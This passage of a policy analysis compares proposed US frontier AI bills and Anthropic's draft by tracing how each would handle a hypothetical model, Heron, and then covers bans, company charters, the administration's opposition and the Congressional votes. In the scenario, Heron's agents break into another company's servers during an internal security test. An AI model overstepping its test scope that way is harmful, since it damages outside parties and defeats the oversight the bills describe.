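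Anthropic's draft would keep a model available while the government tried to prove its case in court, so the burden of proof would fall on the government, which has less information than the company. This is nearly the reverse of the FAA system that Amodei had praised. The argument for going to court first is reasonable, since a judge can stop officials from using AI rules to punish a company they dislike. But a company could get the same protection by appealing after the government had blocked its model.

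The draft also let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests he is right to worry.

The draft would never have let Commerce set standards for the evaluators or the models, and it would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. But Hashim credits the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and ways of dealing with containment failures and automated AI research.

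After the leak Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and said that the company would revise it. Amodei's outline of 30 November went much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main elements:

- Risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally.
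- Independent safety tests, with government authority to block unsafe models.
- Embedded evaluators with access like that of employees.
- A wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor.
- Safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further.

Amodei presents these as a minimum and opposes broad restrictions on state laws, as thezvi notes. His outline is therefore much closer to the SAFE draft than to the bill his company, Anthropic, was showing legislators six weeks earlier. Anthropic may have changed its mind under criticism, or its lobbyists may have been aiming for what they thought could pass. Legislators will learn more from whether Anthropic supports SAFE's specific clauses than from either the outline or the bill.

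### One model under four laws

Suppose an American company trains a model called Heron, and the SAFE, American AI Security, FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills are fully in force. Training Heron takes 2 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $280 million at the chip price and speed used above to estimate the cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Heron turns out to be very good at breaking into computer systems.

- **1 March:** training ends.
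- **15 March:** staff begin using Heron to write code and do research.
- **20 May:** during an internal security test, Heron's agents break into another company's servers.
- **1 September:** the company plans to release Heron to customers.

**The SAFE AI Act** would catch Heron first. Government evaluators would test it before 15 March, more than five months before release. If they found that it fell short of government standards, the Commerce Secretary could block the release. Using the emergency power to keep Heron from the company's own staff would be harder. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs describes that power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The company would argue in March that a model running only on its own computers poses no such danger. The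 break-in in May would refute that argument, but by then Heron would have attacked someone.

Under **the American AI Security Act**, the company would have to give Heron to the NSA by 3 July to be sure of releasing it on 1 September, because a review can last 60 days. By then, staff would have used Heron for 110 days, and the break-in would have happened six weeks earlier. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking and would probably recognise the danger. It could make the company fix the problem before release if it finished the review in time. The NSA would see Heron earlier only if the Commerce Department's detailed rules defined "deployment" to include a company's use of its own model.

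**The FRONTIER Act** might catch Heron in May or not until the following year. Heron exceeds the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so auditors would examine how the company manages its risks. If they came every January, they would miss the whole period of internal use and return four months after release. The company might have to report the break-in sooner, depending on how the revised bill defines an incident. Under the July version, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which might not include a break-in that hurt nobody.

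**The AI Kill Switch Act** would apply to Heron last. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses.) The break-in of 20 May therefore falls outside the bill on both counts, and the Hugging Face attack probably would have too.

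Even on release day, the law might not cover Heron, because it applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the prior year. Suppose Heron earns $500 million a month. If "prior year" means the previous 12 months, the law would apply from about 1 October. If it means the previous calendar year, the law would apply from January, perhaps when the company was about to replace Heron with something better. The law would cover Heron from release only if it treated Heron as a new version of an older product that had already earned enough.

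Once the law applied, the company would have 15 days to report an incident, and DHS could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, which is serious but perhaps not overwhelming for a company that earns more than $16 million a day from Heron. The bill would still be useful because it would make companies build and maintain a means of shutdown, but it should also cover internal models and incidents that begin in a test and spread beyond it.

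Under existing law, some officials would learn about Heron early. If the company planned to offer the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission during training, soon after passing 10^25 operations. California could expect a summary of any assessment of internal risks by about mid-June. But neither the Commission nor California could stop the company from using Heron in its own American offices.

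If a more efficient developer built an equally capable model with a twentieth of the computation, the training run would use 10^25 operations and cost about $14 million. The FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills would not apply. The American AI Security Act still might, because Commerce would write the definition.

### Bans and company charters

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, which would make most of these procedures unnecessary for the most dangerous systems. The summary of their bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people, for example by overthrowing the US government.

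The definition is the weak point of the bill. Current models already exceed most people at some mental tasks and fail at others, so a court might read the definition broadly enough to cover models on sale today, or so narrowly that a company could continue until its model outperformed people at everything. The sponsors would also need inspectors and tests much like those in the SAFE draft to tell which training runs would cross the line, so their ban is better understood as an additional limit than as a replacement for a regulator.

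Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, would regulate the company itself. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter approved by Congress, with reapproval every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, and that executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Such personal liability might have helped at Boeing, where managers did not pass on bad news. The framework also covers union rights, board seats and ownership of data centres, which may be worthwhile aims but would give opponents many more reasons to vote against the safety rules.

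### The administration's case against mandates

The Trump administration objects to most mandatory rules, arguing that they would slow American companies in the race with China. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a deliberate shift away from the Biden administration's focus on risk. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in June it was still sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

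The administration has opposed far more than licensing. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would mainly have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. Such light duties would hardly have affected the race with China, so the administration's argument is much weaker against them than against a long compulsory pause.

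In September Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. His suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, and the leaked Anthropic draft gives it some support. But if companies ask for regulation that suits them, Congress can write stricter rules than they want.

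Industry groups also make an argument about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that replacing state AI laws with one national rulebook would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption, and that no independent body produced the estimate. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, whereas frontier rules bind only a few very large developers.

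The association has a point about duplication. A developer that suffers a serious incident may soon have to report it to California, New York and the European Union under three sets of definitions and deadlines. A federal floor would add a fourth set, unless the law let one report satisfy several authorities. Even so, Congress has shown little support for simply overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

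### The votes in the next Congress

Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

The next Congress will probably be friendlier to regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. It is less clear who would lead the work on regulation. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are resisting one because it would take work away from them.

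A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far.
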